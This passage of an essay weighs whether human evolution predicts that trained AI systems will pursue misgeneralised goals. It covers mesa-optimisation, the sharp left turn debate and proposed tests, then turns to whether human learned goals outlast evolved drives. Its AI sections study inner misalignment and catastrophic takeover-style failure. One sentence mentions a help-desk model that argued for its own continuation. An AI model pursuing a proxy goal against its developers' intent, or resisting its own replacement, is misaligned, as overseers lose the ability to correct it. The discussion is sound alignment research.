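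Adding a penalty for using the popular name would make the experiment harder, but not necessarily more informative. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for a match and loses 4 for using the popular name. If it expects its partner to use that name, it still gains 6 points by doing the same, so it can follow the convention purely for the reward. To find out whether the convention had become a goal, researchers could let the group settle on a name and then have each agent choose alone, with no partner to match and extra points for choosing any other name. The agents would need to know that the rules had changed, or they might keep the old name out of confusion. An agent that understood the new rules and still gave up the extra points to use the group's name would have acquired something closer to a value.

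## Does human evolution predict how trained AI systems will behave?

The agents that ran past the coin were simple programs in a simple game. Some researchers expect much more capable AI systems to pursue the wrong goals too, and they point to human evolution as a precedent. Their argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sex, good food and status, and they pursue these even when their fitness falls as a result.
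3. Training likewise optimises an AI system for a target that its developers choose.
4. An AI system may therefore come to want something other than that target, and pursue it when circumstances change.

The argument from human evolution has a modest version, in which a trained AI system may depart from its target by an unknown amount, and a strong version, in which it will depart so far that the result is a disaster. Evidence for the modest version is not enough to establish the strong one.

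### How the argument developed

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set the argument out formally. They began with the difference between having a purpose and pursuing a goal. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a person chose that design, but nothing inside the cap searches for ways to keep the water in. Some AI systems might contain such a search, comparing possible plans and choosing the one that scores best on an objective of their own. There would then be two objectives:

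θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the system's weights, the adjustable numbers that set the strength of its connections, and π is its behaviour. "Argmax" means the choice that maximises the quantity after it, and E is an average over situations. In the first line, training finds the weights whose behaviour scores best on the developers' objective, O_base. In the second, the system finds the behaviour that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. Training scores only behaviour, so two systems that behave alike get the same score even if they pursue different objectives.

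Hubinger and colleagues give an example much like CoinRun. An agent earns reward for reaching doors in training mazes where every door is red. If there are 100 doors, an agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things can both score 100. If 5 of the doors had been blue, the agent that seeks red things would have scored only 95, leaving an error for training to correct.

They used human evolution as an illustration, citing the decision not to have children as a possible case of human aims departing from what selection favoured. Our ancestors wanted food, mates and company for their own sake, so they did not have to work out how each one helped them reproduce. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

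Hubinger and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they did not expect the comparison "to live up to intense scrutiny". They called it an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, which can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

Later writers put more weight on the comparison with evolution. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a 2023 dialogue, quotes Nate Soares as saying that apes couldn't reason about fitness, and that when humans became able to, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms. He expects an AI system's good behaviour to fail in a similar way when its abilities increase sharply. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the comparison for general readers in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

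*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) makes a modest claim and a stronger one. The modest claim, which Soares thinks should be uncontroversial, is that people trade fitness against other things. He asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. Few people would, however much they love their children. The stronger claim is that if an AI system valued goodness only in the way that humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Even if he is right, that doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a system.

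### Which parts correspond?

Hubinger and colleagues compare training an AI system with human evolution, while other researchers compare it with what a person learns in a lifetime. In the table, "architecture" means the layout of the network, and "context" means the text a model has in front of it, such as instructions and earlier messages.

| Humans | AI systems, if training is like evolution | AI systems, if training is like a lifetime |
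|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | Developers' search for better designs |
| Genes | Weights | Architecture and training code, including any reward function |
| Brain wiring at birth | The same weights, with no growth in between | Weights before training |
| Lifetime learning | Learning from context | Training |
| Brain wiring in an adult | Weights, plus what the model has picked up from its context | Weights after training |
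| Culture | Text that models leave for one another | Training data |

The comparison between training and evolution is inexact because selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, whereas training adjusts each of a network's weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that having to fit a brain's design into DNA may have favoured brains that search for their own plans, because searching is a compact way to produce complex behaviour. Training puts no such limit on a network. The comparison with learning over a lifetime is also inexact, because a newborn already has hunger and pain to guide it, while a network usually starts with random weights and depends on its developers for feedback.

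### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

Quintin Pope argues for the second comparison in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). In his account, evolution shaped people's behaviour indirectly, by giving them brains with certain learning rules and internal rewards. Each brain then learned for decades without further correction from selection. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Developers, by contrast, repeatedly score an AI system's behaviour and adjust its weights in response.

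Pope also denies that modern humans are like a trained system in unfamiliar surroundings, because someone who grew up with supermarkets and contraceptives learned in that world from the start. The difference between ancient and modern people is therefore more like the difference between two networks trained with the same code on different data. We can learn little from it about how a trained network will behave when its circumstances change.

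The "sharp left turn" in the title of Pope's essay is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour doesn't keep up. Advocates of this prediction often cite the rapid rise of human technology. Pope attributes that rise to culture, which let people keep some of what earlier generations had learned. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would have advanced about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover. He accepts that AI could still advance suddenly for other reasons, for instance if AI systems speed up AI research.

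Pope overstates the contrast between humans and other animals. He says that death wipes out what each generation of animals has learned, but young vervet monkeys ate the same colour of maize as their mothers. This hardly affects his argument, because human culture accumulates far more.

Pope's conclusion is more doubtful. He says that if we understand why evolution had some result, and the mechanism is missing from AI development, we shouldn't cite evolution at all when forecasting AI. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Pope's rule is reasonable where the mechanism is missing, and he makes a good case that AI development lacks the mechanism behind the human leap in ability. But the argument about goals needs only a cue that coincides with the target during training, and CoinRun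 had such a cue even though its training didn't involve biological evolution.

Comparing AI training to learning within a human lifetime isn't wholly reassuring either. A child whose parents punish lying may learn to be honest, or may learn not to get caught. The parents see the same behaviour in both cases until the child has a chance to lie safely.

The debate has since moved towards how developers will train and use future systems. *A lens on the sharp left turn*, a LessWrong post, accepts that current training is more like one continuous lifetime than a series of discarded ones, but concludes that the analogy is "not quite" dead. In January 2025 the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who also has a theory of how the brain's built-in drives guide learning, reviewed the dispute and found reasons for both reassurance and concern, though he ended up mostly pessimistic. He traced part of the disagreement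 to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them. Those conditions are a better guide to how the systems will behave than human prehistory is. A system that learns for long periods without correction would have more in common with the brains in Pope's account than today's systems do.

### Was fitness ever the target?

The writer Kaj Sotala objects to the first step of the argument. He says that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and isn't a goal that selection installs in anyone. *Concepts of fitness and selection* supports the first claim. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, which is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

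Sotala gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. He starts with 100 moths that together carry 120 copies of a gene variant for light wings and 80 of one for dark wings. He breeds all of the palest moths, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies, the next generation receives 5,400 copies of the light variant and 2,600 of the dark one. The light variant therefore has a fitness of 45 (5,400 ÷ 120) and the dark one 32.5 (2,600 ÷ 80). Fitness here measures how strongly the breeder favoured pale wings, but it would be odd to say that he was breeding moths for fitness.

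The trait that natural selection favours can also change. Soot from factories made dark wings better camouflage for peppered moths in England, and cleaner air later made pale wings better again. Developers can reward the same thing throughout training, so Sotala expects AI systems to pursue their targets more reliably than humans pursue fitness. He adds that humans still pursue many of the things selection favoured, such as the survival of their children.

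Pollution changed which colour helped the moths, but colour mattered throughout because it affected survival and reproduction, so it is reasonable to treat those as the constant target. Similarly, in AI training, a tactic that beats weak opponents at Go may stop working as the opponents improve, even though the program is always rewarded for winning.

Sotala is right that selection didn't try to make people want fitness and then fail. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but this doesn't reassure him, because an AI system might likewise conclude that humans are too incoherent to have clear goals. Sotala rightly accepts the more modest argument that a disposition can keep operating after it has stopped producing the result that made it common. But falling fitness doesn't show that people have abandoned everything selection shaped them to care about.

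### Does population growth count as success?

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are an example of successful alignment. He measures success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and says humans have more than 10,000 times as many as a typical great ape species. Many individuals fail to reproduce, but he thinks only the species' total matters. He also says that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, we should expect to find traces of other intelligent species that died out this way.

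His critics reply that selection within a population favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, which needn't increase the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10 per cent more offspring than their neighbours, but once everyone carries it, the conflict it causes reduces everyone's offspring by 20 per cent. The gene spreads through the whole population, which then has only 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many offspring as before. By Cannell's measure this is a failure, even though the gene kept becoming more common. Cannell answers that selection also acts between groups and species. His critics accept this but think that selection within populations is much stronger.

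The lack of ruined animal cities is weak evidence about whether intelligence leads to extinction. As far as anyone knows, only one species on Earth has developed advanced technology, so there are no other cases to examine. Human numbers may also stop growing, given how far birth rates have fallen.

Byrnes raised a deeper problem in the discussion of Cannell's post. Human history so far fits many possible targets, including copies of genes in DNA and copies of genes in any form, even in a computer simulation. If people one day moved their minds into computers and gave up their bodies, they would score zero on the first target but might do very well on the second. We can't infer the real target from past success, just as we can't infer what an agent is looking for from its success in mazes with red doors.

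Cannell's objection defeats the claim that humans are an example of total failure. Agents with imperfect motives can produce a great deal of what selection favoured, and can do so for a long time. But the human species can survive with many childless people because others have large families. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, so if one has learned the wrong goal, the others probably have too.

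### What contraception adds

Understanding what a process selected for doesn't by itself make anyone want it. People who use contraception know that it prevents pregnancy. Byrnes gives the clearer example that many people understand that donating sperm or eggs would spread their genes, yet most of them don't donate. The human case is most useful on this point, because advanced AI systems will presumably understand what their developers want. The CoinRun agents didn't understand what their designers wanted, so their mistake might seem to be a failure of intelligence.

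Contraception is weaker evidence that goals will depart far from the target, because many people who use it also want children. Sotala points out that some foragers also limit their families, by killing newborns. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births during one period of fieldwork ended in infanticide. If parents have always weighed children against other things, contraception may have changed how they limit their families more than it changed what they want.

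Our ancestors also had no chance to learn what selection favoured. Hubinger and colleagues note that early humans couldn't have inferred from their senses that DNA existed, so a wish to spread it would have required an inborn model of DNA. Language models, by contrast, learn from text full of descriptions of what people want. It should therefore be easier to train a model to share its developers' goals than it was for selection to produce a human who wanted genetic fitness. Training may still produce a model that pursues a simpler cue if doing so earns the same reward.

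### What would count as evidence?

Byrnes says the human case shows that a system trained for some target won't necessarily want it. He doesn't think the human case can be used to estimate how likely an AI system is to fail catastrophically, because that depends on how the system learns. In 2023 he guessed that the kind of advanced AI he expected had about a 50 per cent chance of failing this way, but he didn't base this on evolution.

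Experiments on AI systems could provide better evidence. Researchers could train capable models on tasks where the intended target always coincides with a simpler cue, then test them on tasks where the two differ. If a model could correctly state what its developers wanted but skilfully pursued the cue instead, that would support the argument, and more strongly if more capable models did this at least as often as weaker ones. It would count against the argument if models chose the intended target more often as they became more capable, even though pursuing the cue would have earned just as much reward in training.

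The argument from evolution concerns inner alignment, which is whether a system's own objective matches the reward. Harmful behaviour alone wouldn't show a failure of inner alignment, because developers sometimes reward something other than what they intend. Hubinger and colleagues call this a problem of outer alignment. The help-desk model that argued for its own continuation had learned to do so from its training examples, so its behaviour isn't evidence of an inner mismatch.

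Pope's view can also be tested. He listed eight techniques for making models behave as intended, such as training on human feedback, and eleven advances that made models more capable or cheaper to train. Across the 88 pairs of technique and advance, he expected some interference but nothing catastrophic. His view gains support if such techniques keep working as models improve. If one worked well on a series of models and then failed badly on a more capable successor, the comparison with evolution would deserve more weight, especially if the successor had been learning without supervision.

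## Do learned goals have a force of their own, or borrow it from evolved drives?

The hunger strikers of 1981 had a political cause, but they also wanted their comrades' respect. Tibetan monks faced exclusion if they left, so religion may not have been their only reason to stay. The fourth test for an override was the hardest in both cases, because another evolved drive might explain what people did. A sceptic could argue that this is true of every case, and that a learned goal moves people only because approval, status, attachment or some other evolved drive gives it value. If so, people can override one evolved drive only with another, and culture only affects which one they act on.

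The objection combines three claims that we need to keep apart. Suppose that a girl practises the piano because her mother praises her, and that at forty she still plays every evening. The sceptic might mean that:

- her love of music originated in an evolved drive, because she first valued playing for her mother's approval;
- it depends on an evolved drive now, so she would lose interest if playing no longer satisfied one;
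- an evolved drive controls it, so she would take up tennis if the people she admires came to prefer tennis.

Even if a learned goal grew out of an evolved drive in childhood, it may no longer depend on that drive in middle age. If it still does, the drive doesn't necessarily control it, just as a lamp needs electricity but the electricity doesn't determine where someone points it.

### From Hume to an inherited core

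David Hume wrote in his *Treatise* that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", a line that *Empirical and Rational Normativity* analyses. Part of his claim is that beliefs and desires together cause what we do, but only desires supply the motivation. On this view, a prisoner may believe that a hunger strike will embarrass the government, but he won't start one for that reason unless he wants to embarrass it.

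In *Moral Motivation*, the philosopher Michael Huemer argues against Hume that reason sometimes produces moral judgements, and that these can move people to act independently of their desires. A follower of Hume can reply that anyone who acts on such a judgement must want to do what is right. But if every motive counts as a desire, Hume's claim is true by definition and doesn't explain where desires come from.

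Even if Hume is right, he doesn't say that desires must be inherited. The wish to embarrass a government, for example, is a desire nobody is born with. The sceptic must also assume that learned desires get their force from inherited ones.

Tooby and colleagues argue that a learner without any preferences could never acquire one. They also think that the inherited core of preferences must be large, because people need different standards for different things. People judge food by its flavour and friends by their kindness, for example, and a program that swapped those standards would fail. Some motives need not be part of the core. People walk, for instance, because it gets them to things they already value. But Tooby and colleagues call it a "shell game" when other researchers describe a motive as acquired without specifying how people acquired it and from what.

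That demand is fair, but the argument concerns what learning needs in order to start, so it supports only the claim about origins. Another difficulty is the size of the core, which includes preferences for approval over disapproval, understanding over confusion, and skill over ineptitude. Each drive added to the core makes it easier to find one behind any goal, so we learn less by finding it.

### Byrnes's two-part brain

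Steven Byrnes makes a stronger case for the sceptic, because he describes how inherited rewards might keep acting on learned goals throughout life. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his division of the brain into a subsystem that learns from experience and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that sets goals and sends rewards. Byrnes assigns more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume, including the cortex, to the learning subsystem. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains no concept of debt or justice, but it can reward a hungry person for eating. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come "directly or indirectly" from these built-in rewards.

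In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes explains how a learned goal can affect behaviour. The brain gives each thought a valence, a positive or negative value. If the thought of getting up has a positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If its valence is negative, another thought replaces the thought of getting up. Byrnes treats a thought's valence as roughly the sum of the values of its parts, so it depends on which parts a person attends to. Someone who thinks of the gym as a way to keep a New Year's resolution is more likely to go than someone who thinks of it as loud, cold and smelly.

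Suppose a woman has promised to fast, and that for her, missing dinner has a value of −3 and keeping her promise has a value of +4. The total is +1, so she fasts. If the smell of cooking lowers the value of missing dinner to −5, the total is −1 and she eats.

Byrnes traces values such as the +4 back to innate drives. Whether they still need those drives depends on how the brain updates them. His own account is more complicated, but a simple rule from the psychology of learning shows what is at stake:

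V′ = V + α(r − V)

Here V is the value that the pianist gives to playing, and V′ is that value after one more evening. The reward she gets that evening is r, and α is her learning rate, between 0 and 1. If praise is worth 1, V climbs towards 1. Suppose it has reached 1 when the praise stops. If α is 0.1, V loses a tenth of its value each evening and falls to 0.12 (0.9²⁰) after 20 evenings, which means her love of music still depended on praise. But if α has fallen to 0 by the time the praise stops, V stays at 1 without any reward, much as the agents that ran past the coin kept running after their training had ended. Two goals with the same origin can therefore differ in whether they still depend on it, and we can learn which kind a person has only from evidence about how people's values change.

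Byrnes can also explain persistence without assuming that learning stops. In *Social drives 2*, he proposes an innate drive called Approval Reward. People feel pleasure when their friends, or people they admire, seem to think well of them, and also when they imagine this. Imagined approval is weaker than real approval, but it is always available, and Byrnes suspects that people may turn to it 10,000 times a day. If imagined praise is worth 0.3, V falls towards 0.3 instead of 0. Even if the pianist's mother died years ago, the pianist may still be playing partly for her imagined approval.

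The figure of 10,000 is a guess, but others have also proposed that people inherit a reward of this kind. In a University of California news article by Estrada, Daniel Sznycer, lead author of a 2018 study of pride, calls the feeling "an internal reward" for acts that make others value us.

Byrnes argues that even people who believe they are defying society to be themselves are almost certainly following norms from elsewhere, perhaps from historical figures or film characters. This may often be true, but if the admired person can be dead or fictional, hardly any behaviour could count against his theory. A better test would be to study sociopaths, who Byrnes thinks feel little or no Approval Reward. If approval gives ideals their force, sociopaths should hardly ever keep to an ideal at their own expense. Even if this were found, other differences between sociopaths and other people might explain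 it.

The drive that sustains a practice may differ from the one that started it. One reader objected that approval can't explain why people first punished norm-breakers, because nobody would have expected approval for it before the custom existed. Byrnes replied that anger over conflicting preferences could have come first, such as when one sister wants pizza and the other wants sushi. Once people had learned what such anger signals, they could earn approval by showing it on behalf of something their friends liked.

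Evolved drives could give learned goals their force without determining what those goals are. Groups may admire different things, so we can't predict whether a man will join a monastery or a bank just from knowing that he wants approval. The same applies to valence, or how good or bad an option seems. Carruthers, in *On Valence*, reports a growing view that humans and other animals make intuitive decisions by comparing the valence of their options. He argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for an animal's fitness. If so, the representation can be wrong, as it may have been for the Efe smokers. A man could learn from others to feel that celibacy is good even though it reduces his fitness.

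### Can a goal outlive its motive?

Allport's *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937) is the best-known reply to the sceptic and predates all of these theories of the brain. It opposed psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts, and who therefore explained both a collector of bric-a-brac and an old philanthropist by the parental instinct. Allport accepted that adult motives grow out of earlier ones, but he thought the remaining tie was "historical, not functional". The earlier motives no longer sustain the adult ones, just as a seed no longer feeds the grown tree.

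Allport's examples came mostly from everyday life. A sailor goes to sea to earn a living, becomes a wealthy banker and still longs for the sea. A craftsman can't bring himself to do careless work, even when high standards cost him money and his reputation no longer depends on them. A mother who didn't want her child cares for him at first because she fears the neighbours' criticism. She comes to love him, and stands by him when he has become a criminal and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him.

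In each case the behaviour continues after one motive has gone, but another evolved drive may have taken over. This is especially likely for the mother, because caring for a child may awaken an inherited attachment. The craftsman is a better example of a learned goal with its own force, since he loses money and doesn't need praise. But even he may be enjoying his own skill, which Tooby and colleagues include among people's inherited preferences.

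Allport also cited experiments in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often performed it when they were full. Other rats kept taking a long, difficult path for a time after they had learned an easier one. W. C. Olson irritated rats' ears twice, four days apart, with collodion, a liquid that dries into a film. A month after the experiment began, he could find no trace of irritation under a microscope, but the rats were still cleaning their ears a great deal. Industrial researchers had found that people kept working at a faster pace after their employers withdrew the incentives for it.

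These results show that behaviour can outlast its original reward, but habit could explain them. A rat that keeps taking its old, long route hasn't necessarily come to value long paths. We have better evidence of a goal when someone finds a new way to achieve it after the old way stops working, as when a banker who misses the sea buys a boat.

The psychologist William McDougall raised a related objection. If practice turned activities into motives, the activities we have practised most should drive us most, yet few people feel an urge to get dressed for its own sake. Allport conceded that perfected skills seldom motivate anyone, but argued that an activity has a force of its own while it remains unfinished. A child learning to walk does it for fun, but an adult walks to get somewhere. People never perfect art, science or religion, so these can motivate them for life. He pointed to experiments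 in which people remembered interrupted tasks better than completed ones and returned to them despite considerable opposition.

This makes Allport's theory more plausible for a religious ideal than for a routine. It also gives the sceptic another evolved drive to point to, because people may have inherited a dislike of leaving things unfinished. But that dislike wouldn't explain why one person keeps working on a sonata and another on a proof. If it motivates both of them, their goals may depend on an evolved drive that doesn't determine what those goals are.

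### Serving the person against the genes

Stanovich gives a different reply, which concerns whose interests a goal serves. In his account, genes built flexible minds because long-lived, complex animals need more autonomy than bacteria, whose genes can specify their responses closely. In her review of his book, Blackmore reports that he compares these animals to a robot exploring Mars. Signals take too long to reach Mars for engineers to steer the robot from Earth, so they gave it general goals and enough intelligence to pursue them. Stanovich argues that genes likewise keep humans on a very long leash, and that sociobiologists were wrong to treat it as short.

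The philosopher Sven Walter describes the psychology behind this in another review of Stanovich's book. Fast, automatic systems prompt people to eat fat and sugar, which helped their ancestors store energy. A slower analytic system lets people recognise that they would rather stay healthy, so they can overrule the prompt. The automatic systems usually serve both the person and the genes, but serve the genes when the two conflict.

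Stanovich explains how reasoning that evolved because it helped genes can also work against them. But he doesn't refute the sceptic, because people's own interests may largely be what evolved drives make them want. Prospect's *What drives the human* gives contraception as an example of his theory, but couples who use it are still following an evolved drive.

Walter questions whether genes explain our mistakes, and whether analysis alone can correct them. In one of Stanovich's examples, people choose an insurance policy that costs $80 a month and has no deductible over one that costs $40 a month and has a yearly deductible of $400. The first policy costs $960 a year. The second costs at most $880, even if the customer pays the full deductible, so it is always cheaper if the cover is otherwise the same. Walter can't see how such mistakes would benefit anyone's genes. He adds that people who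 make errors about probability need a class in probability theory, because exercising their analytical skills won't be enough. If he is right, people often need to learn something from others before they can overrule an automatic response.

### Wanting to want

When a dieter resists cake, she acts on one of her desires and against another, so we need some reason to call one of them more truly hers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt suggested one in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), where he argued that people have desires about their own desires. He imagined two addicts who crave the same drug and both take it. One hates his craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead, while the other is happy to be an addict. When they take the drug, only the unwilling addict's craving defeats a motive he has sided with.

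Stanovich uses a similar idea when he asks whether someone who wants more chocolate cake should want to want it. The idea also distinguishes two monks who both remain celibate. One feels sexual desire but wants his vow to prevail. The other wishes he dared to leave and stays because he fears exclusion. Only the first monk sides with the religious goal.

Frankfurt explains what it means to side with a motive, but not where the desire to do so gets its force. Byrnes suggests that much of it comes from approval. He imagines wanting both to read in bed and to walk outside. If his friends admire people who spend time outdoors, he will probably think that he really wants to walk and that his reading is an addiction. If they admire well-read people, he will blame restlessness when he goes for a walk. Approval would largely determine which desires he wants to have and where he applies willpower,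 though Byrnes accepts that other things matter too.

The philosopher Gary Watson also objected in 1975 that a desire about desires is still a desire, and it isn't obvious why it should represent what the whole person wants. Stanovich's example of Huckleberry Finn shows why this matters. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery although he has learned to think that this is wrong. Huck believes he ought to follow his conscience, but he acts out of sympathy and friendship instead, and most readers are glad. Here an evolved response is better than the learned principle it opposes. Stanovich attributes this to Huck having absorbed the principle from his culture without ever reflecting on it.

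### Are memes or people in charge?

Someone who resists an evolved drive for the sake of a harmful idea may be no better off. In a 2007 interview, Keith Stanovich therefore described the rebellion in two stages, with people dealing first with hosting genes and then with hosting memes. Times Higher Education's *Break the shackles of genes and memes* calls memes the worse of the two, because a meme for martyrdom can spread while a gene for sterility would die out.

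Nobody could live without ideas learned from others, so Stanovich recommends testing them. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* lists three of his rules:

- Choose memes that accurately reflect reality.
- Choose memes that don't prevent you from adopting others later.
- Avoid memes that resist evaluation.

The rule about reality suits beliefs better than goals, because a martyr's wish to defend his religion can't be true or false in the way his belief in heaven can. The rule about keeping options open is too strict for goals, because people who marry or take a lifelong vow mean to rule out some alternatives. The rule about evaluation is more useful, because members of a movement that punishes doubt can't easily find out whether they would still support it after thinking it through.

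These rules are memes too, and Stanovich accepts that people have no neutral standpoint from which to judge memes. In a chapter on the subject, he calls the task a "Neurathian project", after the philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. The sailors can replace any plank, but they have to stand on the others while they do it.

Blackmore agrees with much of this but asks who is doing the rebuilding. She and Stanovich both reject the idea of an inner self that is aware of everything in the brain and controls it, and she ended her own book on memes with the words "there is no one to rebel". Without such a self, she sees no reason to side with the human organism against its genes and memes. One could equally side with the ecosystem, with human genes, or with great science and literature.

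Her question about which side to take is a good one, but it is about what people should value, which a theory of replicators can't answer. Her conclusion that nobody can rebel doesn't follow. In the same review she says the human organism has its own agenda, to survive and be happy. A commenter makes this point in *Stanovich, The Robot's Rebellion review*. An organism that wants several things can act on one want against another, whether or not it has an inner self.

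The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that memes help to create human minds, so an independent mind that protects itself from memes is a myth. He still thought people could have control, because a person includes the brain, the body and the ideas acquired over a lifetime, and this whole system can examine some of its parts and reject them without a separate inner self. He had warned in *Elbow Room* (1984) that if you define yourself too narrowly, you can treat almost everything as external to you. If he is right, a person's memes are part of the person, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two is in charge.

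We can still observe whether a woman's judgement controls a belief by seeing whether she can give it up once she finds out that it is false or harmful. The answer may differ from one belief to another in the same person.

### Taking the reward away

Researchers could test whether a learned goal has a force of its own by creating one with a known reward, removing the reward and measuring how long the goal lasts. Fasting would be a suitable goal, because hunger opposes it and healthy adults can safely miss a meal.

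For the first three months, volunteers would join groups that skip lunch every Wednesday. In some groups, chosen at random, members whom the others admire would praise those who fasted. In the rest, nobody would comment. The researchers would then divide the groups that had received praise into three sets for the following year:

- Praise for fasting continues.
- Praise for fasting ends, and everyone knows it.
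- The same admired members now praise people for coming to a shared lunch on Wednesdays.

Each of the sceptic's claims predicts a different result.

| Claim | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The goal originated in approval | More people take up fasting in groups with praise than in groups without it |
| The goal depends on approval now | Fasting declines where praise has ended but not where it continues |
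| Approval controls the goal | Fasting declines faster where people can earn praise by eating lunch than where praise has simply ended |

If the volunteers' values changed at the same rate as the pianist's, fasting would keep 12 per cent of its value after 20 Wednesdays without praise. If imagined praise were worth 0.3, fasting would keep about 39 per cent. If people in the groups without praise fasted as often at the end of the year as at the beginning, that would be good evidence that fasting doesn't depend on approval. The groups with a shared lunch would provide a harder test, because a woman who knows that the people she admires want her at lunch can't easily enjoy imagining their approval as she fasts, though she might imagine someone else's.

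If the researchers could see who had fasted, they would become an audience too. They need only group averages, so the volunteers could wear glucose sensors that label each reading with the wearer's group instead of a name. Volunteers would also rate their hunger to show whether the drive was still active. To distinguish a goal from a habit, the researchers could schedule medical checks that require a midday meal every Wednesday for a month. People with only a habit would probably eat the meal and not make up the missed fast, whereas people who valued the fast might fast on Thursday instead.

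A fast that lasted through all this could still depend on another evolved drive, perhaps through pride in self-discipline or a wish to look slim. No experiment can remove every evolved drive from a person, so sceptics should say in advance which one they think sustains the goal. Researchers could then remove its reward too. Sceptics could name another drive after each failed prediction, but their objection would become less credible.

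We also can't learn much about a vow kept for fifty years from a year of missed lunches. The closure of the Tibetan monasteries in 1958 may offer better evidence, because monks lost the communities that had rewarded their celibacy and didn't get them back for about 20 years. If some of them could have married but kept their vows because of their religion, the goal outlasted much of the approval that had supported it. A monk who was 20 in 1958 would now be about 88, so researchers have little time left to interview survivors.
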